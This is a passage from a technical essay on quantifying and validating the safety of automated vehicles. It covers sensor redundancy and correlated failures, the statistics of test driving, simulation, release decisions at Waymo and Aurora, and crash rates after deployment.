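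Multiplying the miss rates also assumes that the car responds when either subsystem reports a danger. The car then also reacts to false alarms from either one. Driving Vision News reports Mobileye's calculation that braking on a signal from any one of three sensors would triple the probability of unnecessary braking. With two equally good subsystems, that probability would roughly double. If the car braked only when both reported a danger, a miss by either would prevent braking.

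### Multiplying 10,000 hours by 10,000 hours

Jack Weast, who worked for both Intel and Mobileye, quantified this approach in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*. Each of the two subsystems has a safety-relevant failure once in 10,000 hours, and multiplying the two figures gives one failure in 100 million hours for the car. Weast describes this as 10,000 times safer than a human driver. But the paper also gives a figure of 50,000 hours between injury accidents for human drivers, which would make the car 2,000 times safer.

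The larger problem is that multiplying two hourly rates gives a result per hour squared, not per hour. To get a rate, one also needs to know how long each failure lasts. If subsystem A fails at a rate λ_A and each failure lasts τ_A hours, A is out of action for a fraction λ_A τ_A of the time. Subsystem B therefore begins to fail while A is out of action at a rate of λ_A τ_A λ_B. Adding the cases in which B fails first gives

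joint failure rate = λ_A λ_B (τ_A + τ_B).

Weast's result is correct only if the two durations add up to one hour.

| Duration of each failure | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 180 billion hours |
| 30 minutes | 100 million hours |
| 10 hours | 5 million hours |

Weast's figure is far too pessimistic for momentary, independent misses. But if a sensor stays misaligned for a whole shift before anyone notices, the figure is 20 times too optimistic, and the car falls short of the paper's goal of 10 million hours. A developer who relies on two subsystems therefore needs to show how quickly the car detects that one has stopped working properly.

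Shared causes matter more than any of these durations. If 1% of each subsystem's failures also affect the other, the car has a joint failure about once in a million hours, even if every failure lasts only a second. To reduce that to once in 10 million hours, at most 0.1% of each subsystem's failures could affect the other.

Testing would require much less driving if the sensors could be counted as independent. Weast estimates that 100 vehicles could demonstrate 10,000 hours between failures within a few months. The paper overstates the driving needed without independence by equating 10 million hours at 30 mph with 30 billion miles. The correct figure is 300 million miles, which is still a lot for a developer to repeat after a major software update.

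### Programmers and neural networks that make the same mistakes

The best-known test of independence comes from ordinary software. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported on 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests.

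Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed together. Even if each of the 27 programs had failed independently in 1% of cases, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of eight or more failing together in at least one of the million cases would have been about 1 in 5,000.

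The programs probably shared errors because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar. Even so, several programs with partly shared errors may be more reliable together than one alone, and other researchers argued that better development practices would make errors more independent. But keeping teams apart is not enough to justify multiplying their programs' failure rates.

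Neural networks have a similar problem. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten characters and small photographs, varying the training data, network designs and starting values. Even the most different networks made errors with a correlation of almost 0.60, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always fail together. If two detectors each missed 2 in 1,000 vehicles and their errors had a correlation of 0.60, the second would miss about 60% of the vehicles that the first missed, compared with 0.2% if they were independent.

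Training the networks to make different errors brought the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Showing them different views of the same object reduced the correlation more efficiently. Gottschalk and colleagues did this by projecting three-dimensional digits onto up to five flat images to imitate separate sensors. The reduction was still not enough to get the full saving in test data that independent systems would allow.

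These were toy tasks, so 0.60 is not an estimate of the correlation between a real camera and a real radar. The real figure could be far lower, because cameras and radar measure different things. Published measurements of how often a car's camera, lidar and radar miss the same object on the road are hard to find. A developer that assumes independence therefore needs its own data, or at least a calculation of how much dependence the design can tolerate.

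### Making the channels more different

In BMW's example, the channels use separate training data so that one odd recording or wrong label doesn't influence all of them. The engineers also check the training and evaluation tools for errors. Separate data help less if all the datasets lack the same kind of vehicle. If the engineers use camera images to label the radar data, the radar network may learn to ignore objects invisible to the camera.

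Judging by the toy experiments, using sensors that work on different physical principles probably does more to make channels independent than training them on separate data. Such sensors collect different information about the same object, whereas separate training only changes how the channels interpret it. A developer can strengthen the argument for independence by testing whether each sensor's known causes of misses also affect the others. For example, because glare can make a camera miss a vehicle, engineers would check that radar and lidar detect the vehicle from just as far away when the sun is behind it.

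### Putting the dependence into the calculation

Even different sensors will share some causes of failure, so Werling and colleagues recommend including the known common causes in the risk model. The simplest way is to split the test data by cause. Suppose each of three channels misses 2 vehicles in 1,000 tests. If the engineers pool the results, they estimate each miss rate at 3/1002, and the vote fails with a probability of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. But suppose all the misses happened in the 100 tests with a dark, low trailer. The estimate for those tests is 3/102 per channel, compared with 1/902 for the other 900. If a tenth of real encounters also involve such trailers, the vote fails with a probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, nearly ten times the pooled estimate.

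BMW models detection distances with a Bayesian network, which represents how the variables influence one another. For each encounter, the simulation draws one speed, one angle and one sideways offset and uses them for all three channels. A high speed therefore shortens all three detection distances, as it would on the road.

Werling and colleagues advise engineers not to leave out a factor that affects several channels, even if its effect on any one channel is weak, because a weak common influence can make a vote much less reliable.

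The model treats any variation in detection distance that the known factors don't explain as independent noise, so it can still miss some dependence between sensors. Some of the unexplained variation may come from something that affects all the sensors, such as the shape of the vehicle. Suppose two channels each detect the vehicle too late in 1% of encounters, and their unexplained errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. Both would then be late in the same encounter about 13 times as often as if they were independent. Engineers can check for this by comparing the channels' unexplained errors in the same encounters, and can include any correlation they find in the simulation.

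Complete misses are harder to model because there are so few. Werling and colleagues mention the beta-factor model as an option but warn that its parameters are hard to estimate from rare failures. A developer can at least calculate the largest β at which the car still meets its limit. If the design fails when the channels share 1 in 1,000 misses, the safety case needs very strong evidence that they share fewer.

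The most practical way to get that evidence is to test all the channels together in the conditions most likely to make several of them miss a vehicle at once. Suppose these conditions make up 1% of encounters and joint misses happen only in them. The vote could then fail in up to 5 in 100,000 of those encounters without exceeding the overall limit. The engineers could show that the vote meets this limit with about 20,000 tests without a joint miss, instead of two million. But they would have to be right about where joint misses occur. If the channels also jointly missed one vehicle in a million in ordinary conditions, that alone would be twice the overall limit.

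## Testing the whole system before release

The estimates so far depend on assumptions about how sensors, software and brakes work together. A developer could avoid many of these assumptions by driving the finished car on ordinary roads and counting the injuries it causes. But severe injuries are rare, so the car would have to drive for an extremely long time before the count was informative.

### Why driving alone takes too long

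Suppose a car causes severe injuries at a constant rate of λ per hour, each independent of the others. The probability that it drives for T hours without causing any is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit, a car exactly at the limit must have only a 5% chance of getting through the test without an injury:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rule from ISO 21448. For BMW's example limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour, the rule requires 20 million hours of driving. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would need about 67 years. Only hours in motorway traffic jams would count for BMW's system.

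A safe car can also fail this test. If its true injury rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 20 million hours without a severe injury. Even at a tenth of the limit, it fails about one time in four. The developer can't keep driving after a failure until the car passes, because that would raise a dangerous car's chance of passing above 5%. Betschinske and colleagues say the developer may have to modify the system and start again. A test planned from the start to allow one severe injury needs about 32 million hours.

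Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation published the classic version of this argument in 2016. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 20% better takes about 5 billion miles, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020).

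These figures assume that the car stays the same throughout testing. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* argues that if a developer changes one line of the planning software, testing must start again, because the change may have introduced a new failure. This requirement is too strict if the developer has good evidence that the change is harmless. But such evidence is hard to get after retraining a large neural network.

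### Counting something more frequent

Developers can shorten the test by counting dangerous behaviour instead of injuries. Suppose needless braking is allowed to cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour, a tenth of BMW's limit. If 1 in 100 needless brakings leads to a rear-end collision and 1 in 10 of those collisions causes a severe injury, the car may brake needlessly 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. Demonstrating that rate takes 200,000 hours instead of 200 million. But the two fractions have to be right for the car being tested, which may brake harder than the cars in the accident statistics.

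Disengagements, in which a test car's automated driving ends early, are much more frequent than injuries and useful for finding faults, but they are a poor measure of safety. Zhao and colleagues point out that supervising drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes overlook a danger. As the system improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so disengagements can fall faster than danger does. A decline over past versions also cannot show that the latest update was an improvement.

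Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing test driving, including redundancy, simulation and Bayesian statistics. They found substantial shortcomings in all ten and concluded that none could fully replace road tests. This conclusion is more credible because Continental, the car-parts supplier that funded the work, would have benefited from being able to do less test driving. The researchers also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 that suggested about as much test driving for Level 3 as for current Level 2 systems. That amount can only be enough if other evidence supports most of the safety claim.

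### What prior evidence can add

In the 1990s, researchers facing the same problem with civil aircraft concluded that confidence in such low failure rates has to come partly from evidence other than safe operation, as *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) recounts. Bayesian statistics can combine the two kinds of evidence, but the developer normally has to state how likely each possible failure rate was before the test. Hardly anyone can justify such a detailed statement, and the result depends heavily on it when the data contain few or no failures.

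Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The developer states only what it can defend, for example that it is 90% confident the car has at most a hundredth of the human fatality rate. The calculation then uses the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement. If the test drive is free of fatalities, the least favourable case is a 90% chance that the car only just meets its goal and a 10% chance that it is just worse than the claimed limit. For 95% confidence at the end, the result simplifies to

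distance = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − g),

where θ is the prior confidence, g the goal and p the limit that the developer wants to claim. With θ = 0.9, Zhao and colleagues need 69 million miles to show that the car is as safe as human drivers, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With θ = 0.1, they need 476 million. The same formula with 90% prior confidence would reduce BMW's 20 million hours to about 5 million.

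*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high prior confidence could make the required testing feasible. But most of the final confidence then comes from the prior. In the 69-million-mile example, the driving only reduces the remaining doubt from 10% to 5%. With a prior confidence of about 50%, the method saves no driving. Zhao and colleagues hope to justify high confidence with simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is plausible for a subsystem that stops the car after a computer failure, but much less so for one that must recognise pedestrians.

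The method also cannot support a death rate lower than the developer's original goal, however many miles the car drives without a fatality. A single death in testing greatly increases the miles needed, because the developer's prior statement also fits a car that almost never fails, and a death is strong evidence against having such a car. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a developer with 90% prior confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to claim one death in 243 million miles after one death in testing. A Bayesian who started by treating all failure rates as equally likely would need 1.15 billion.

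Software updates can require a lot of additional driving for the same reason. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further driving. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the old version's requirement because the developer was 90% confident that the old version met a very strict goal, and has only a weaker belief about the new one. Good evidence that an update is harmless can save far more driving than a larger fleet would provide.

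All these calculations treat each mile as a separate trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts this, and finds that seeing some failures can allow the assessor's confidence in the car to keep growing. This odd result may be because a perfect record could mean either that the car is safe or that the miles were too similar to count as separate trials.

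### Simulating the partly blocked lane

BMW's approach needs much less driving because the engineers simulate each hazard and multiply the result by how often the hazard arises. For the partly blocked lane, they draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The car's speed and the stopped vehicle's angle and sideways offset affect how far away each of the three sensor channels detects that vehicle. These detection distances, the car's speed and the braking error determine the crash speed. The crash speed and the masses of the two vehicles determine the probability of injury.

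For each simulated encounter, the computer draws the conditions from fleet data. In the example, 72% of the stopped vehicles are cars and 28% are trucks. The simulation preserves links between conditions that often occur together, such as a large offset and a deep intrusion into the lane. The computer then draws three detection distances and calculates the rest with simple physics.

Each channel requests braking at its detection distance or at the calculated safe distance, whichever is shorter. Because two of the three channels have to agree, the car reacts at the middle one of the three distances. If d is the distance left when the brakes take effect, the crash speed is

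v_crash = √(v² − 2 × 7 × d),

where v is the initial speed in m/s and 7 m/s² is the braking deceleration. If the value under the root is negative, the car stops in time. The following example uses invented detection distances of 30, 18 and 14 m, a delay of 0.5 seconds, a safety margin of 1 m and a braking error of 0.5 m.

| Step | At 54 km/h | At 36 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance, including the margin | 24.6 m | 13.1 m |
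| Distance at which two channels have requested braking | 18.0 m | 13.1 m |
| Distance left when the brakes take effect | 10.0 m | 7.6 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 16.1 m | 7.1 m |
| Result | Hits the vehicle at 33 km/h | Stops 0.5 m short |

The harm from a crash at 33 km/h depends on what the car hits. A two-tonne car that hits a 1.5-tonne car loses about 14 km/h in the impact, while one that hits a 20-tonne truck loses about 30 km/h. Models based on accident data convert each vehicle's change in speed into a probability of injury for its occupants.

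Werling and colleagues simulated 100,000 encounters with a partly blocked lane. The average probability of a severe or fatal injury was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. The car meets a partly blocked lane 0.02 times per hour, so this one hazard causes 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ such injuries per hour, more than seven times BMW's limit for all hazards together.

The 95% confidence interval is about ±19%, and a million samples would narrow it to about ±6%. But this interval covers only the randomness of the simulation, so if the braking model is wrong, running more samples won't correct the error.

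Most of the risk comes from late detection. Two or more channels miss the vehicle completely in about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, according to the earlier voting estimate. Even if every such encounter ended in a severe injury, they would account for only a fifth of the total risk.

### From the risk estimate to a redesign

The engineers use sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly the result depends on each input, to find out what to change. One version, which compares all the simulated encounters, showed that the car's initial speed mattered most, because a faster car detects the obstacle later and needs more room to stop.

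The engineers capped how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it, after ruling out a lower top speed and a shorter delay for filtering out false detections. The cap slows the car mainly where vehicles are likely to stop between lanes.

Werling and colleagues chose the cap using the other version of sensitivity analysis, which changes one design value slightly and measures the effect on risk. They say the chosen cap keeps total risk within the limit, but they publish neither the cap nor the new risk figure. The example is therefore better evidence for the method than for the redesigned car. The redesigned car also now depends on measuring the speed of the neighbouring lane correctly.

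### What different tests can reveal

The simulation needs data from real tests, and each kind of test has its own gaps.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public roads | Unlisted hazards, and how often known ones occur | Very rare dangers |
| Test track | How real sensors and brakes cope with a rare, dangerous situation | Situations nobody thought to stage, and differences between dummies and real road users |
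| Replayed recordings | How new software interprets real sensor data | How traffic would have reacted to a different manoeuvre |
| Simulation | The effect of many combinations, including ones too dangerous to stage | Anything missing from the models of sensors, vehicles and people |

Replays are especially useful after a software update, because the team can compare both versions on the same data. They are harder to interpret once the car behaves differently from the recording. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the recording does not show whether braking was necessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains that analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. The answer depends partly on how they model the other drivers.

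In scenario testing, developers choose challenging situations instead of waiting to meet them on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method does not always find the faults that matter most. A team with 1,000 tests and 100 types of scenario could run each type ten times, or choose encounters at random according to how often they occur on the road.

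| Fault | Chance that scenario tests find it | Chance that random tests find it |
|---|---|---|
| Affects half the encounters of a type that makes up 0.1% of driving encounters | 99.9% | 39% |
| Affects 1% of the encounters of a type that makes up 20% of driving encounters | 10% | 86% |

The fault in the second row affects four times as many encounters on the road, yet the scenario tests would probably miss it. The team can keep scenario testing and run more tests of common types, or use both methods. The number of scenarios passed doesn't measure risk. To estimate risk, the developer has to multiply the failure probability in each type of scenario by how often that type occurs, as BMW does.

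In its collision avoidance testing, Waymo simulates dangerous situations created by other road users and compares how often its system and a reference driver crash or cause serious injuries. The reference driver is a model of an unimpaired person who is always watching the conflict. Waymo reported in 2022 that, in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its system would have prevented 75% of the crashes and the reference driver 62.5%.

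This comparison is useful before release because both drivers face the same situation and the developer doesn't need years of crash data. However, it does not cover conflicts that the automated car starts, or show how often careful driving would have prevented the conflict. Koopman raises the same objection to the reference model.

### Whether the simulator matches the road

A simulated car may fail less often than a real one only because its sensors make different errors from real sensors. BMW's engineers reduce this problem by measuring detection errors on the test track and feeding random errors with the same statistics into the simulation, instead of relying on artificial camera images. They also compare some simulated encounters with the behaviour of the real car. The simulation reproduces only the kinds of errors that occurred in the track tests, so if those tests included no glare,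 it will omit the errors that glare causes.

Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check that compares a simulator's final results with those from the road. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). To pass, the simulator needs 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. The confidence is only about 83%, so the simulator fails. After an improvement, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and passes.

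The team then simulates 50,000 scenarios and gets a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 3.0%. This narrow interval describes only the simulator's near-miss rate. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with a near-miss rate from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and more simulation cannot narrow that range. A simulator can also have the right overall rate but the wrong mix of near misses, for example too many in rain and too few at night.

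This check is much less useful for severe injuries. At BMW's estimated rate of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, 500 real encounters would almost certainly include none, so a simulator that never produced an injury would seem to match perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say developers also need evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models.

A simulator that is accurate for one version of the driving software may not be accurate for the next. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* gives the example of new software that occasionally does something strange and confuses human drivers. If the simulator does not model their confusion, it will not produce the resulting crashes. The paper concludes that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving software. That is true for claims about all traffic, but too pessimistic for claims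 about a stationary vehicle in a blocked lane, because that vehicle does not react to the car.

### Results that look too good

BMW's simulation of the blocked lane contains only what the engineers put into it. The automated car stays in the middle of its lane, drives at a constant speed until it brakes, and can hit only vehicles that protrude at least 1 m. Nobody gets out of the stopped vehicle, so even a hundred million samples would never include a driver stepping into the lane. A few thousand recordings of real encounters might include one.

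Another danger is testing the software on data used to develop it. Suppose a detector misses 10 vehicles in 1,000 recordings, and the engineers retrain it on those 10. A second run on the same recordings may show no misses even if the detector is hardly any better at detecting new vehicles. Werling and colleagues therefore keep separate data for validation and recommend restricting the development team's access to it.

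Even separate data lose value with repeated use. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a detector on the same 1,000 recordings, and every version has a true miss rate of 3 in 1,000. If their misses were unrelated, the chance that at least one version missed nothing would be 64%. The real chance would probably be lower because similar versions miss similar vehicles, but the team should still test the chosen version on fresh recordings.

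Cautious assumptions can also make a result too optimistic. If engineers assume that the car brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 7, they will overestimate how often it hits a stopped vehicle. But if they use the same assumption for needless braking, the simulated car slows less sharply, and they underestimate how often the driver behind runs into it. Werling and colleagues recommend using sensitivity analysis to find the cautious assumptions that affect the result most and replacing those with better data.

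Assuming independence to simplify a calculation can have a similar effect. The collision model in *MTBF Model for AVs* is correct only if perception errors are equally common in safe and dangerous situations. Suppose an error would cause a crash if it occurred during a particular 20% of driving time. If errors were three times as common in these dangerous situations as in safe ones, perhaps because stationary vehicles are harder to detect, the true collision rate would be more than twice the calculated one.

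Even conservative Bayesian inference can give an optimistic answer if the developer uses it carelessly. The least favourable beliefs for calculating confidence in a limit differ from those for calculating the average failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues show that swapping them makes the car look safer than the evidence allows.

Missing details in the test records can have the same result. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two misses. If the log records only that there were four failures, an assessor cannot tell how many were misses. They found that conclusions from such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Developers should decide what to record before the test cars start driving, because they may be unable to recover the missing details afterwards.

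## Deciding on release and checking the case in operation

Even careful testing leaves some doubt, and someone has to decide whether the car may drive without a person ready to take over. The developer then has to keep checking that decision, because a large fleet can collect more driving data in a month than the test cars did in years.

### How Waymo approves a new version

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo approves each new version of its system. Every assessment method has an owner, who recommends targets and reports on how the new version did. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board makes the final decision and is accountable for it. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them after a bad result.

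The reviewers use twelve criteria.

| Criterion | What the reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and put the resulting safety measures in place |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the car passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance | How the car compares with a reference driver when someone else causes a conflict |
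| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or holds up traffic |
| Road rules | How often the car breaks them |
| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity situations | How the car handles them, and how often engineers discover new ones |
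| Known bugs | The worst plausible result of each bug |
| Risk management | Whether the company reviews and resolves the remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | Whether the company notices new dangers in operation and reacts, if necessary by suspending the service |

Waymo does not require a version to meet every target. The board weighs the results together, and Favarò and colleagues say that a single failing indicator seldom shows that the risk is unreasonable, although single events have blocked releases. This flexibility makes sense if the car narrowly misses one target in a small sample. But it could let a good collision forecast make up for poor compliance with road rules. Koopman's set of separate limits would prevent this. The board could keep some flexibility by giving a written reason for each missed target and recording the miss as an open risk.

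Waymo already keeps a record of this kind. If a risk is still above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it, it becomes an "Escalated Issue". Someone has to review and approve each one, and the company sets deadlines for resolving them.

The board can also attach conditions to a release. It can prohibit driving in dense fog, limit the total distance the fleet may drive, allow more driving in some cities than in others, or introduce the new version a few cars at a time.

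Favarò and colleagues disclose Waymo's criteria and the people responsible, but not the numerical targets, the minimum scores or the number of open issues. They argue that industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure. That is a reason not to impose Waymo's numbers on other companies, but a weak reason to keep the numbers secret. Without the numbers, outsiders can see that Waymo has a careful process but cannot tell how safe a car has to be to pass.

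### Aurora closes its safety case

Aurora said it would not remove the driver from its automated trucks until it had closed its safety case for the route between Dallas and Houston. According to Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations*, a team first defines what evidence would be enough for each claim, then collects it. A safety case lead assesses the evidence and can demand more before closing the claim.

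Aurora measured its progress as a weighted percentage of completed claims, which was 97% at the end of October 2024 and reached 100% in April 2025. It began regular driverless deliveries on 27 April, only in daylight and clear weather, according to its *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). A Safety Review Board of senior managers signs off on each release, and the chief executive, Chris Urmson, is the accountable executive.

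The case can score 100% even if the truck failed some tests. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that when the truck fails a requirement, the company can fix the problem, reduce the risk or have the board accept it. Aurora's public documents do not list the risks that the board accepted or explain how the company weighted the claims, and Aurora briefed government officials confidentially. The company announced the April launch before the case was complete. This does not show that anyone closed a claim too early, but a list of the accepted risks would help outsiders judge whether the schedule influenced the decision.

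Less than three weeks after the launch, Aurora put an observer in the driver's seat. Urmson (2025), in *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, wrote that the truck manufacturer PACCAR had asked for this because of "certain prototype parts" in its vehicle. He said that the observer would not drive and that safe operation did not require one, citing nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests. He did not identify the parts, and Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) reports that PACCAR declined to comment. The number of tests doesn't settle the disagreement, because outsiders don't know how many covered those parts.

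Aurora launched a second generation of trucks in July 2026. The trucks can run without an observer, but PACCAR and Volvo were still deciding whether to allow this, according to 中财网's *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026). By then, Aurora's system had driven almost 440,000 driverless miles, too few to compare serious crashes usefully.

### One indicator, from claim to response

After release, the developer monitors safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold. Wagner and Carlan distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes and near misses, from leading indicators, such as sensor failures and missed detections. Lagging indicators measure danger more directly, but leading indicators give earlier warning because their data accumulate faster. The developer has to keep checking that the leading indicators predict danger.

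Aurora gives hard braking as an example. A single hard stop may be the right response to a surprise, but the company investigates if hard stops become more frequent. It has not published the rate of hard stops that triggers an investigation.

The partly blocked lane shows how a developer could set such a threshold. The three channels stay within the hazard's limit of 5 failures in 10 million encounters if their misses are independent and each channel misses at most about 4 of every 10,000 stopped vehicles. The safety case therefore needs a claim that the radar channel misses no more than this proportion. The indicator is the number of encounters in which the camera and lidar both detect a vehicle but the radar detects nothing.

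The fleet of 100,000 cars in the earlier example meets about 16,700 such vehicles a month. Suppose the developer investigates whenever the radar misses ten or more of them in a month.

| True radar miss rate | Expected misses per month | Chance of reaching the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Half the permitted rate | 3.3 | 0.2% |
| The permitted rate | 6.7 | 14% |
| Twice the permitted rate | 13.3 | 86% |

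A lower threshold would detect a problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

If the radar's miss rate has doubled and the other two channels are at their limits, the vote fails in 8 of every 10 million encounters. The car no longer meets its limit, but this would cause only about one collision across the fleet every six years. The indicator would probably show the problem within a month or two.

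Once the radar reaches the threshold, the developer should reopen the claim and find out where the misses happened. Werling and colleagues' framework lets the developer switch the system off on certain road sections. If most of the misses happened in one tunnel, BMW could disable the system there and leave it on elsewhere. If they happened all over the network, the developer would have to lower the car's speed or suspend the system everywhere. Wagner and Carlan say a violated claim may require grounding the whole fleet while engineers look for the cause. On the disabled sections, the sensors should keep recording while a person drives, because the developer needs data to show that a fix works.

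This indicator can miss serious failures. If the radar and lidar both miss a stopped vehicle and only the camera detects it, the record looks like a false alarm from the camera, so engineers have to review camera-only detections too.

A car cannot directly measure how often it misses something. For pedestrian detection at a crosswalk, *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) suggests using indicators the car can measure instead, such as the neural network's estimate of its own uncertainty, the weather, the time of day and the car's speed. These could help a car decide when to slow down. But a network can report low uncertainty and still miss a pedestrian, so the developer still has to compare the indicators with known misses.

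### Waymo's first 271 million miles

The strongest evidence from operation comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas and publishes the difference. The approximate crash counts below are derived from its figures.

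| Crashes with | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault. Random variation in its 185 crashes would change the 82% difference in injury crashes by only about three percentage points either way, so chance alone cannot explain the difference. The result depends mainly on whether the figure for human drivers is right.

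The human crash rate can be adjusted for location. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8. If the taxis do three quarters of their driving in the centre, the fair comparison is with a human rate of 5.0. Waymo calls this a dynamic benchmark. The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the taxis look better when, as here, they do more of their driving than humans do in the area with the higher crash rate.

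Waymo's researchers also raise the human crash rate to account for crashes that are never reported to the police. American government researchers estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, humans would have about 698 injury crashes instead of 1,026, and the reduction would be 73%. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the 1,026 figure were more than five times too high.

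Comparisons between human and automated driving are also better when both sets of data cover the same period, because crash rates change from year to year. Files that Waymo (2025) released used human crash data from 2022. Waymo (2026) describes its newer comparison as covering the same areas over the same period.

Earlier studies found similar reductions. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a peer-reviewed analysis of 56 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. Waymo employees wrote that study too, so an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, is a valuable check. The institute studied about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human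 Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

The institute's figure is not directly comparable with the 82%, because many police-reportable crashes injure nobody. The institute also found that Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin. This result is probably based on few miles, because Waymo opened its service there to the public only in 2025. It is still a good reason to publish results for each city as well as the average.

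### What the comparison cannot show

Some critics object that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo partly addresses this by comparing the cars with human drivers in the same cities, but the results still don't apply to unmapped country roads. They may not apply to motorways either, because the human benchmark in an earlier version of the analysis covered only surface streets, according to Waymo.

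The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Sober people in new cars would do better, but they would need an injury crash rate below a fifth of the average to beat Waymo's record. They probably wouldn't do that well, although Waymo's rate must be less than 82% below theirs.

Nobody yet knows whether the cars prevent deaths at the same rate as injuries. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, American drivers would have caused

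271 million × 1.09 / 100 million ≈ 3 deaths,

in slightly fewer than three fatal crashes. But Waymo counts every crash involving one of its cars, and an American fatal crash involves about one and a half vehicles on average. The comparable human figure is therefore about four fatal crashes. This is a rough estimate, because the national rate includes motorways and country roads.

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most about three were fatal. At least one was fatal, in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo taxi, and killed someone in another car. Even if Waymo's cars were involved in fatal crashes as often as human drivers, there would be a 43% chance of seeing three or fewer. The large reduction in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but deaths are too rare to confirm it.

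This may change fairly soon. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, the number of fatal crashes expected at the comparable human rate would reach ten in about two years. If Waymo's cars had still been in no more than three by then, chance would be a poor explanation, because a count that low would occur only 1% of the time at the human rate.

### School buses

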